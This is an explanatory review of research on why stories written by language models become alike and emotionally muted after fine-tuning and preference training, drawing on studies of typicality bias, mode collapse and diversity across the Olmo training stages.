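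The researchers then changed the objective. Its penalty combines a reward for variety with a reward for staying with texts that are probable under the starting model, and both normally carry the same small weight, β. When variety got twice the weight of the other reward, one story was about a Dr. Alanna and her mother and the other about a Dr. Emma Hughes and her sister, with far fewer breakdowns. That supports their diagnosis, although the stories are still alike in that all these doctors have a relative in medical trouble. Some of the sameness may also have been there before DPO, because the starting model had already been through instruction training.

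### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025, on the ICML 2026 programme) that raters lean towards typical text, whatever the request. They support this claim of a typicality bias with several findings from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge things more likely when they come easily to mind. They find text truer and better when it is easy to process, and they examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. Zhang and colleagues did not test these findings on readers of fiction, who may also want a story to surprise them.

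To add the bias to the mathematics, they split the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π₀(y | x)

The first part is how good the text really is. The second is a bonus for typicality, measured by the log-probability that a base model gives the text, and α is the size of the bonus. (The paper also includes a term that depends only on the request, which cancels out.) Putting this score into the solution gives:

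π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If several texts are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α is positive, this power is greater than 1, so the most likely of these texts becomes even more likely relative to the rest.

For example, the starting model might use three equally good openings for the bear story 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 1 + 5 = 6. The sixth powers of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are about 0.0156, 0.0007 and 0.00006. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give the trained model's frequencies, roughly 95%, 4% and 0.4%.

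The raters behind this result would hardly seem biased, and each might sincerely say that all three openings were fine. At α = 0.5, they would prefer the most common opening to the second most common only 56% of the time, and to the rarest 61% of the time.

The derivation uses the same model to measure typicality and as the starting point for training. In practice, training usually starts from an SFT model, and Nik Khah and Bahreini found that SFT had already made stories more predictable. The bonus for typicality may therefore act on a range of stories that has narrowed before any rater votes.

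### What the preference datasets show

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bonus in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings and tested whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality with two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 respectively, each with a margin of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful (odds of 1.42 to 1 with Llama and 1.47 to 1 with GLM). When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

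They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and measured typicality with five smaller base models. The chosen answer was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was 58% to 60% in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, where GPT-4 made the choices. So the preference for typical text isn't limited to human raters, though GPT-4 may have learned it from them.

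These estimates of α can't be used directly in the example of the three openings, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole text, while Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average per token. For a story of 300 tokens, a bonus of 0.57 per unit of the average equals about 0.002 per unit of the total. At β = 0.1, this makes the exponent 1.02, whereas using 0.57 directly would make it 6.7. For a joke of 20 tokens, the exponent would be about 1.3. Even 1.02 can matter over a long text, because the probabilities of whole stories differ by enormous factors. Odds of 1.42 to 1 between two answers become about 33 to 1 at β = 0.1, multiplied by the ratio the starting model gave them. So the bias that Zhang and colleagues measured could push stories noticeably towards the typical, but it wouldn't by itself give one of three openings 95% of the stories.

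Another problem is that typical text may also be better text. Zhang and colleagues matched the pairs on correctness, but not on clarity, coherence or length. A base model gives a low probability to a fresh image, but also to a clumsy sentence or a detail that contradicts the previous paragraph. Nik Khah and Bahreini faced the same problem with their pairs of stories. Length could matter too. Later tokens are usually easier to predict, so longer answers may count as more typical, and raters often favour longer answers for other reasons. Part of α is probably a preference for competent writing, but we can't tell from the data how large that part is. In addition, HelpSteer measures how helpful a chatbot's answers are, which is very different from how much readers enjoy a story.

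### Why no vote corrects the result

Even if readers dislike being given the same story again and again, their votes may not stop it, because a rater sees only two answers to a single request, and sameness is only visible across many answers.

Zhang and colleagues print three stories that one model wrote when asked for a story about a bear. In all three, an old bear ambles through the mist or the forest along a path it has walked for fifteen or twenty years. When they asked for stories opening with the words "Without a goodbye", all three examples began with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed lying cold, while a man called Liam wondered why. None of these openings is bad, and a rater who saw an Elara story beside a clumsier one would rightly pick the Elara story. A hundred raters could each make this choice without knowing that the other ninety-nine had also picked a story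 about Elara.

Raters can only choose the better of two answers, so they can't object when both begin with Elara. Whichever they choose, the dataset gains another win for a story about Elara. The reward model also scores one story at a time, so the hundredth story about Elara gets the same score as the first. The objective only averages these scores, apart from the penalty, which contains the one term that favours variety and gives it the small weight β.

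A contractor who reads such stories all week might tire of the name Elara and start choosing the alternatives. If enough contractors did the same, the reward model would learn to give stories with that name lower scores. But the trained model would then favour whichever name scored next highest, and the next batch of stories would be just as alike. Contractors can vote against a particular name or opening, but they have no way to vote for more variety across stories.

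Collecting more votes doesn't solve this either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) notes that these mechanisms persist as the preference dataset grows. A million votes would give the reward model a more exact estimate of the 60–40 split, but training would exaggerate the split just as much.

### Asking for five stories at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The researchers' theory is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with one particular joke and a request for a range of jokes with a varied set. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states with probabilities, its figures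 came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. When they asked for just one state, it kept naming California and Texas.

For creative writing, they used 100 prompts each for stories, poems and jokes, and collected 30 answers per prompt from models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored diversity from 0 to 100 by how much the answers differed in meaning. Separately, 30 people per task rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

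| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The bears became more interesting. One was the spirit of the constellation Ursa Major, another woke from hibernation in a forest of glass, and a third, Bernard, was a tax accountant in Seattle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the judge, rated the poems about as highly as those from ordinary requests. Poems from smaller models lost some quality, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated request overburdens these models.

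By the diversity score, asking for five answers at once accounts for nearly 90% of the gain for jokes and about 60% for stories. In the human ratings of stories, however, asking for five made almost no difference until the request also mentioned probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. In one comparison on simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when the model also had to give probabilities. That test didn't concern stories in particular, so mentioning probabilities may help with fiction but not with other tasks.

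Verbalized Sampling shows that much of the variety is still in the model after training, and that a different request can bring it out. It is weaker evidence about why the variety disappeared from ordinary answers, because the method would work equally well if the objective had narrowed the model without typicality bias.

### Narrowing without a taste for the familiar

Several researchers think that the objective is enough by itself to reduce diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this loss, commonly called mode collapse when it is severe, happens "by construction", whichever algorithm the developer uses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average reward, which the penalty only opposes, whereas Slocum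 and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the penalty. The formula suggests that this disagreement is smaller than it sounds. As β approaches zero, the model produces only the highest-scoring text. A larger β prevents that, but ties the model more closely to the starting model's habits.

Typicality bias is still part of the explanation. If two stories had equal scores, the objective would leave them in their original proportions, and only something like a bonus for familiarity could change that. But exact ties must be rare. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that raters like almost equally. The formula still makes the trained model use the slightly favoured word nearly every time, even if it is the less common of the two.

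This example suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. Typicality bias should push a model towards what its base model already wrote most often, while the exaggeration of majority taste should push it towards what raters liked, even if the base model rarely wrote it. The Reddit voters in the study by Fein and colleagues liked dark humour and jokes about storytelling, so a model trained on their votes might write stories that are similar to each other but unconventional. If a model's base version is public, researchers could count how often that version names a missing woman Elara. If it seldom does, something other than typicality bias must explain why the name is common after training.

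Such a count isn't possible for a model whose developer keeps the base version private. The correlations in HelpSteer and the other public datasets show that the kind of data developers use leans towards typical text. But the size of the effect in a leading company's model depends on which preference pairs the company used, how it set β and when it stopped training, and the correlations don't show any of these.

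Some of the narrowing comes from SFT, which doesn't use preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at successive stages of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and about 70% of the drop between the base model and the DPO version had already occurred by the end of SFT. However, training a model to imitate examples doesn't have to narrow it. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to social surveys. Before this training, three of the four typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. Survey answers are much simpler than stories, but the result suggests that the effect of SFT on variety depends on how varied the examples are and how many the developer uses.

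## Where in training stories become alike

If lay readers' preferences made AI stories alike, a model's stories should still be varied after SFT, when it has only imitated examples, and become less varied during training on preference pairs. The evidence comes from small open models, whose developers publish a version from each stage. In the most detailed study, stories lost most of their variety at SFT, but in other studies, the sharpest fall came at the preference stage.

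### Three training paths

Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 along three training paths that start from the same base model. On the Think path, SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. DPO and RLVR came next. The Instruct path has the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples leave out the reasoning and come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On the RL-Zero path, the Allen Institute skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. This path has six versions, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

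The researchers tested 13 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, contested questions and stories. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model wrote 16 answers to each one. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning.

Their main measure is semantic diversity. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, e, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The formula is:

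semantic diversity = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The average covers all 120 pairs of the 16 answers, and cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A score of 0 means all the answers have the same meaning, and a score near 1 means they have little in common.

The Vendi score expresses the same comparisons as an effective number of different answers:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the 16-by-16 table of similarities with every entry divided by 16. Sixteen identical stories score 1, sixteen stories with nothing in common score 16, and eight copies each of two unrelated stories score 2. Both measures use the same embeddings, so they aren't independent checks on each other.

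Karouzos and colleagues also measured lexical variety by counting different words and short phrases and correcting for length. Finally, they used a classifier to judge whether sentences in the same position in two answers agreed or contradicted each other.

Averaged over all tasks, the Think path lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity at SFT and 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RLVR. The Instruct path lost 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% at RLVR. The Think path ended with 38% of the original diversity and the Instruct path with 34%, while the RL-Zero models kept 93%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different timing to the SFT examples. The Think model's examples came from two teachers with related training and covered a narrow range of answers, which left little variety for DPO to remove.

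### What happened to the stories

For stories, SFT caused most of the loss on both paths.

| Model | Semantic diversity | Effective number of stories, out of 16 | Lexical variety | Wins against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.23 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think, after RLVR | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
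| Instruct, after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, after RLVR | 0.202 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 | 49–55% |

SFT accounts for 88% of the total fall in semantic diversity on the Think path and 78% on the Instruct path. DPO accounts for 10% and 15%, respectively. DPO's large effect on the Instruct path's average comes mostly from other tasks. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, for example, DPO cut the Instruct model's diversity from 0.282 to 0.083.

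Instruct training started from the Think model after SFT, whose outputs had already become less diverse, rather than from the base model. The broader Instruct examples restored only about 12% of the diversity that the Think examples had removed from stories, compared with 40% on the median task. Nobody trained the base model on the Instruct examples alone, so we can't tell whether they would have narrowed its stories as much as the Think examples did.

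The trained models' vocabulary became more varied as their stories became more alike. Sixteen stories from a trained model would use many different words to express a few similar ideas. The classifier still found more contradiction than agreement between their sentences, so the stories wouldn't be copies of each other. Part of the sameness may come from the reasoning that the Think model writes before a story, which the researchers suggest imposes a kind of narrative template. Suppressing that reasoning raised semantic diversity from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half the base model's level.

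The last column of the table shows how an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each model's stories against the base model's. Most of the improvement, like most of the narrowing, came with SFT. Karouzos and colleagues treat these results only as supplementary, because AI judges have known limitations with creative work. The base model is also a weak baseline, since it may not respond to a premise with a complete story.

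Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which were trained on mathematics and code, kept nearly all of the base model's variety. The judge preferred their stories only about half the time, so this training did not noticeably improve the fiction. Commercial developers may train on such tasks for much longer, with different results.

It is also unclear how much of the lost variety was worth keeping. For tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity again among only the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss came from correct answers becoming less varied, and the rest came from wrong answers disappearing. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83% came from correct answers becoming less varied. Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't do the same for them. Some of the base model's 6.9 effective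 stories were probably digressions or fragments that no reader would miss. But the researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, a setting that controls randomness, and the base model would probably have written more varied stories at its recommended 1.0.

### Studies that blame preference training

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO, according to Karouzos and colleagues. It studied stories written from prompts by OLMo and OLMo 2, earlier models from the same laboratory. The researchers also tried to restore diversity by letting the base model influence the trained model's choice of each next word. This produced a significant but modest increase in diversity among stories from the same prompt for every model except Llama 3.1 8B.

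*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) summarises two other studies of preference training, which used different kinds of text or a different starting point. Kirk and colleagues found that a model's outputs were less diverse after RLHF than after SFT. That comparison starts with the SFT model, so it can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed. Liu found that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all the answers to the same question had essentially the same meaning.

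The results for Olmo 3 on TruthfulQA help to explain why researchers disagree. After SFT, the Instruct model kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity, and DPO then cut it by half, much as Liu describes. But the Think model kept only 34% after SFT. So a researcher using the same questions could blame either SFT or DPO, depending on the SFT examples.

Differences in measurement also matter. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, studied OLMo 2, as Peeperkorn and colleagues did, but found the largest drop at SFT. They had a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, read ten answers to one prompt in a row. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. Their score is:

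D = C × a₁₀

Here a₁₀ is the reader's surprise at the tenth answer after reading the other nine, in bits per byte, averaged over different orderings of the answers. C is lower when the reader finds the answers implausible on their own, so that gibberish doesn't count as diverse.

| Stage of OLMo 2 | 150 general requests | 39 requests chosen to allow varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
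| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for 76% of the total drop on the general requests and 63% on the others. DPO accounts for about 22% and 32%, a larger share than it had for Olmo 3's stories. However, the score can also drop because each answer is more predictable on its own, even if the answers have little in common. Khoriaty and colleagues limited answers to 100 tokens, enough for the opening of a story but not for a plot. If DPO mainly makes plots and endings alike, this test would miss much of its effect. That could explain the conflict with *Mind the Gap*, but nobody seems to have checked.

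Zhang and colleagues' results for Tülu 3's poems and Nik Khah and Bahreini's for very short stories also suggest that the sameness comes mainly from SFT. For creative writing in open models, SFT therefore seems to be the larger source. DPO adds to the sameness, but how much varies with the model and the measure.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Another way to find the source of the sameness is to search the training data for words that AI stories overuse. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Each model received five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each.

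Another model then extracted the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. After filtering, 663 words remained, and a statistical test for a break in the frequencies separated the 11 most common from the rest. These are the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place, the lighthouse. At least one of the 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Of the stories by Claude, 56% had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

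The words are far rarer in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno compared the stories with 2,700 contemporary novels and with the fiction that a classifier found in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data | Stories by the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
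| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

Amateur stories from r/WritingPrompts had rates similar to those in the novels. The name Elara is rare in the pretraining data, so a base model would not usually give it a high probability. This is evidence against typicality bias as the explanation for the name, but it is indirect, because Hamilton and Mimno counted words in the data, not in stories by the base model.

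The names appear much more often in post-training data than in pretraining data, but still far less often than in the models' stories. "Lighthouse" is about twice as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, and about 300 times as common in the models' stories as in post-training fiction. Something in training must have exaggerated a weak pattern, although the figures combine four models and only Olmo's data is public.

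Hamilton and Mimno also counted the stories in each stage's data that contain any of the 11 words. They found 2,092 of 68,674 stories (3.0%) in the SFT data, 548 of 6,876 (8.0%) in the DPO data and 370 of 3,408 (10.9%) in the reinforcement learning data. Most of the stories containing these words are therefore in the SFT data, although their rising share across the stages might seem to implicate preferences.

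More importantly, when the data contained a pair of answers, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted one. DPO learns from the difference between the two, so we can't tell from the 8.0% which way training pushed the model. Suppose the words appeared in 8% of accepted stories and 4% of rejected ones, independently of each other. Pairs in which only the accepted story had one of the words would be about 2.1 times as common as pairs in which only the rejected story did. At β = 0.1, perfect training would multiply the odds of using the words by 2.1 to the tenth power, or more than 1,500. A model that used them in 3% of its stories before training would use them in about 98% afterward. If the words appeared in 8% of rejected stories too, training would leave their frequency unchanged, and if they appeared in 12%, it would nearly eliminate them.

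The study therefore doesn't show that raters favoured stories about Elias. Even a clear difference between accepted and rejected stories wouldn't show this for Olmo 3, because its preference pairs came from a rule and a GPT judge. The 10.9% for reinforcement learning is even harder to interpret, because at that stage a model trains on its own answers instead of copying the stories in the dataset.

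Later papers describe Hamilton and Mimno's finding more strongly. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) says they traced the recurring names, settings and professions to preference data, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues call the finding an end-to-end attribution to particular documents. Hamilton and Mimno themselves conclude only that the frequency of such stories in the training data can't explain how often the models write them.

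Removing every story about Elias from the data before training might not help much either, because the model might repeat another name just as often. Mozo Quesada and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models a list of banned names. Other names, many of them invented, became common instead. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, and with ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. This fell to 0.4% only when the researchers asked for several sets of names and chose among them using a running count of names already used.

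### Avoiding adult content and borrowed characters

Hamilton and Mimno suspect that safety training is partly responsible. When they sorted Olmo 3's post-training stories by topic, they found a lot of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Several topics often included crude humour or adult content. Yet Olmo 3 doesn't usually write such material. They speculate that during post-training the model learns to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, and so imitates the safest stories it has seen. A story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, for example, uses no copyrighted character and is unlikely to offend anyone. They leave the idea for future work.

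If they are right, the gentleness of AI fiction may have little to do with lay taste. The clockmakers, innkeepers and bakers in these stories suggest an idyllic, pre-modern world, which a model might produce because it had learned to avoid risk rather than to please sentimental readers. One result fits this idea. In the part of the data derived from WildGuardMix, a collection made for safety training, 22.8% of stories contain one of the 11 words, but that part has only 101 stories.

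Safety training could explain why some stories disappear, but not why the lighthouse story replaces them, since many other stories are also harmless. Another mechanism would have to account for that, perhaps the exaggeration of small preferences.

A simpler explanation may be that models learn from this data to write fan fiction when asked for it, and to write about lighthouses when the request leaves everything open. About three quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of those stories contain any of the 11 words. Users who ask for fan fiction have usually already named the characters and the setting, so the model is unlikely to introduce Elias. If this explanation is right, the relevant figure is how often the words appear in answers to open requests. Hamilton and Mimno don't report that figure, and it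 could be much higher than the overall 3.8%.

Votes can also reflect both safety and taste, as they did under OpenAI's 2019 rules for contractors. To test the safety explanation, a developer could train two copies of a model the same way, but leave the safety examples out of one, then ask both for a story.

### Preferences inherited through imitation

In Olmo 3, the preference stage accounts for 10% to 15% of the lost variety in stories. Most of the remaining loss comes from training the model to imitate other models' answers. Lay preferences could still have contributed indirectly, because those other models may have been trained on them.

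Some of the Instruct path's SFT examples came from GPT models, which OpenAI had trained partly on human preferences. If those preferences had already made GPT-4's stories more alike, a model trained to imitate them would start writing similar stories during SFT, before any preference training of its own. A comparison of training stages would then count the raters' influence as an effect of imitation. The size of this influence is unknown because OpenAI hasn't published the versions of GPT-4 from before and after its preference training.

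The order of the stages also affects how much of the loss each one appears to cause. Suppose SFT and DPO would each reduce 6.9 effective stories to about three if applied directly to the base model. Whichever came second would then appear to cause almost none of the loss, which may be why Olmo 3's DPO stage looks mild on stories. The RL-Zero models show what reinforcement learning does without SFT, but Karouzos and colleagues had no model trained with DPO directly from the base model.

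Two experiments would better separate the causes. A developer could apply DPO directly to a base model and measure the variety of its stories. The developer could also fine-tune the same base model on stories by many different people, written without AI help, and then apply the usual preference training. If the stories stayed varied until the preference stage, Olmo 3's loss of variety during SFT would probably be due to its teachers. Skobelev and colleagues' results with survey answers make that outcome plausible.

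If stories do become alike because new models learn to imitate older models' writing, a developer that stopped collecting lay readers' votes but kept training on that writing would still get similar stories.

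## Whether trained models write more accessible and more sentimental fiction

AI stories could become more alike without becoming easier to read or more tender, for example if they were all bleak monologues. Anyone who blames lay taste for the style of AI fiction therefore has to show how the stories changed and whether they moved toward what lay readers supposedly like. That taste is usually described as a preference for "accessible" and "sentimental" fiction, and each term covers several qualities that can change separately.

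### What the two words mean

Accessible fiction is easy to read, explicit about its meaning and conventional in form. Researchers can measure ease of reading by sentence length, or by how well another model predicts each next word. They can test explicitness by checking whether the narrator states the theme. Signs of conventional form include chronological order, a single plot, a resolved ending and a style close to that of popular fiction. A story can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a detective novel in short, plain sentences may tell its events out of order, and a fable with an explicit moral may be hard to read.

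"Sentimental" can mean that a story contains more emotion, that its emotion is more positive, or that the writer announces and resolves an emotion without earning it. Researchers can measure the first two with an emotion classifier, a program that labels each sentence with a feeling. They can also check whether the narrator names a feeling or draws a lesson from it, but only a reader can judge whether the writer has earned it. A story may fit one meaning and not the others, as when a war novel is full of emotion that is neither positive nor neatly resolved, or a gentle story about a baker is sentimental with little strong feeling.

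In this invented scene, a woman clears her dead brother's kitchen, and the narrator states what she feels:

> Ruth washed her brother's cup and felt a wave of grief. They had wasted so many years on a quarrel. But love, she now understood, does not end when a life does, and a quiet peace settled over her.

The same scene can leave the feeling implied:

> Ruth washed the plates and the pan. Her brother's cup had a brown ring inside it, and she put it back on the shelf as it was. Then she went out and told the landlord that the kitchen was finished.

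The implied version has no emotion words. A reader who misses the unwashed cup will find only a passage about housework, and a classifier might label all three sentences neutral. The stated version contains both a named feeling (grief) and a lesson (love does not end), and a writer can drop the name and keep the lesson:

> Ruth's throat tightened as she lifted the cup, and the smell of cold tea filled the kitchen. Love, she understood, does not end when a life does.

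Recent AI stories often follow this last pattern, in which the body conveys the feeling and the narrator supplies the meaning.

### One model finishes other people's stories

*Narrative Flattening* offers the most direct evidence, because it compares a base model with trained versions of the same model. Researchers at the University of Chicago collected 3,023 short stories published in The New Yorker between 1945 and 2019, 230 stories that 28 recruited writers wrote in workshops from set prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model write the rest, five times for each cut. They did this with the base model and with the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They gave the base model only the truncated story, but also told the trained versions to finish it in the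 same tone, style and voice. They then compared all the continuations with the author's own.

Their classifier gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which they grouped into families. A sentence counts as "conflict" if it expresses anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust, whether or not the plot contains a clash. The table gives the percentage of sentences in the New Yorker stories that fall into each family.

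| Emotion | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth and affection | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

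After training, the model wrote far less conflict than the human authors and far more neutral narration. Most of this change came from imitation during SFT, which accounts for about 93% of the fall in conflict and two thirds of the rise in neutral sentences. DPO's main effect was to halve the share of surprise and curiosity, though in the workshop stories SFT had already halved it. No lay reader labelled Olmo 3's preference pairs, so even the changes during DPO can't come directly from lay taste.

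The researchers describe sadness and warmth as comparatively stable, but this is true only after SFT. Both are much more common in the final model's fiction than in the base model's. The final model wrote slightly more sadness and slightly less warmth than the human authors. The human text has about 5.7 hostile, fearful or sad sentences for every warm one, and the final model's text has about 5.2. On these figures, the trained model's fiction is less emotional than the human stories and barely more positive.

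The base model's figures for the New Yorker stories need some caution. Its continuations averaged 498 words but only 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, while the human authors averaged 16. Sentences that long suggest rambling or broken text, and a classifier that assigns one label per sentence is probably more likely to detect emotion in longer ones. The researchers also sampled every version at a temperature of 1.2, a fairly random setting that may have hurt the base model most.

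The other two sources give a cleaner comparison, because there the base model wrote about as much conflict as people did. In the workshop stories, the share of conflict was 11.2% in the human text, 12.2% in the base model's and 5.9% in the final model's. On StoryStar, the three figures were 9.9%, 9.7% and 5.2%. So the fall in conflict seems real, although the drop from 47% to 8% for New Yorker stories probably exaggerates it.

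In one of the workshop stories, a painter wakes after a painted room seemed to spill into real life. The human author has him smell bacon and suppose that someone called Paul is making breakfast. The base model writes that something is terribly wrong and mentions "paralyzing trepidation". In the final model's version, he sits up with creaking joints and feels "strangely refreshed".

### Even pacing and a popular style

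The Chicago researchers also measured how evenly a story moves from one subject to the next. They used an embedding model to calculate the distance in meaning between each sentence and the one before it. Their measure of unevenness is:

unevenness = standard deviation of the distances / average distance

A story scores higher if it dwells on one thing and then suddenly changes the subject than if it moves in equal steps. For the New Yorker stories, the human authors scored 0.104, the base model 0.096, the SFT version 0.089 and the final model 0.081. The final model's average step was slightly longer than the human one, so its stories move as far overall but at a steadier pace.

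Training made the stories more accessible in the sense that they became easier to follow. In one of the paper's examples, a story about friends in a pub, the human author cuts from a night of singing straight to election day. The final model stays in the same evening and has the friends plan a street dance, so the reader never has to work out how much time has passed between two sentences.

The researchers used a second embedding model that represents how a sentence is written rather than what it is about. Human New Yorker stories were far from the other two groups in style, while the workshop and StoryStar stories were close together. After training, the model's continuations of all three groups were nearly indistinguishable. They were also much closer to the human workshop and StoryStar stories than to the human New Yorker stories, even when the model was given a New Yorker opening and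 told to keep its voice. This is the best evidence that post-training moves fiction towards conventional form.

Style varied between New Yorker continuations at six times the human level in the base model and about half the human level in the final model. Part of this drop came from the instruction. When the researchers gave the base model a similar instruction in plain text, variation fell from 3.0 to 0.7 times the human level on a matched set of stories. The final model's variation was 0.37 times the human level on the same set, so training narrowed the style further. The instruction changed the emotions much less, lowering the combined share of conflict and surprise from 79% to 69%, compared with 21% for the final model.

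*Narrative Flattening* doesn't test reading difficulty, but its word and sentence counts allow a rough check. The final model's sentences average about 15 words in the New Yorker continuations, 13 in the workshop ones and 14 in the StoryStar ones, compared with 16, 12 and 12 for the human versions. Training shortened the base model's long sentences to about the length of human ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured greater predictability after training, which may make stories quicker to read, though a person might not notice the difference.

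### Could this just be good editing?

Editors also cut excess emotion, smooth out erratic passages and keep the style consistent. The Chicago researchers reject the idea that post-training does the same to an overwrought base model, for two reasons. First, the final model overshoots, becoming so muted that its distribution of emotions is further from the human one than the base model's was. Second, The New Yorker's stories are professionally edited, and training moves the model away from them.

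The paper's figures mostly contradict its claim about overshooting. The base model's share of conflict is 27 points above the human level, and the final model's is 12 points below it. For surprise and curiosity, the gap shrinks from 11.5 points to 8. Only neutral narration ends further from the human level than it began, by less than a point. The final model is too muted, but on most measures it is closer to the human authors than the base model is.

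Results from three other model families support the idea of overshooting even less. The researchers compared the base and trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but not the stages in between. For New Yorker stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 55–68% to 33–39%, within about two points of the human authors' share in each family. In the workshop and StoryStar stories, all three trained models still wrote more of these emotions than people did. Olmo's training may therefore be unusual in pushing the share well below the human level.

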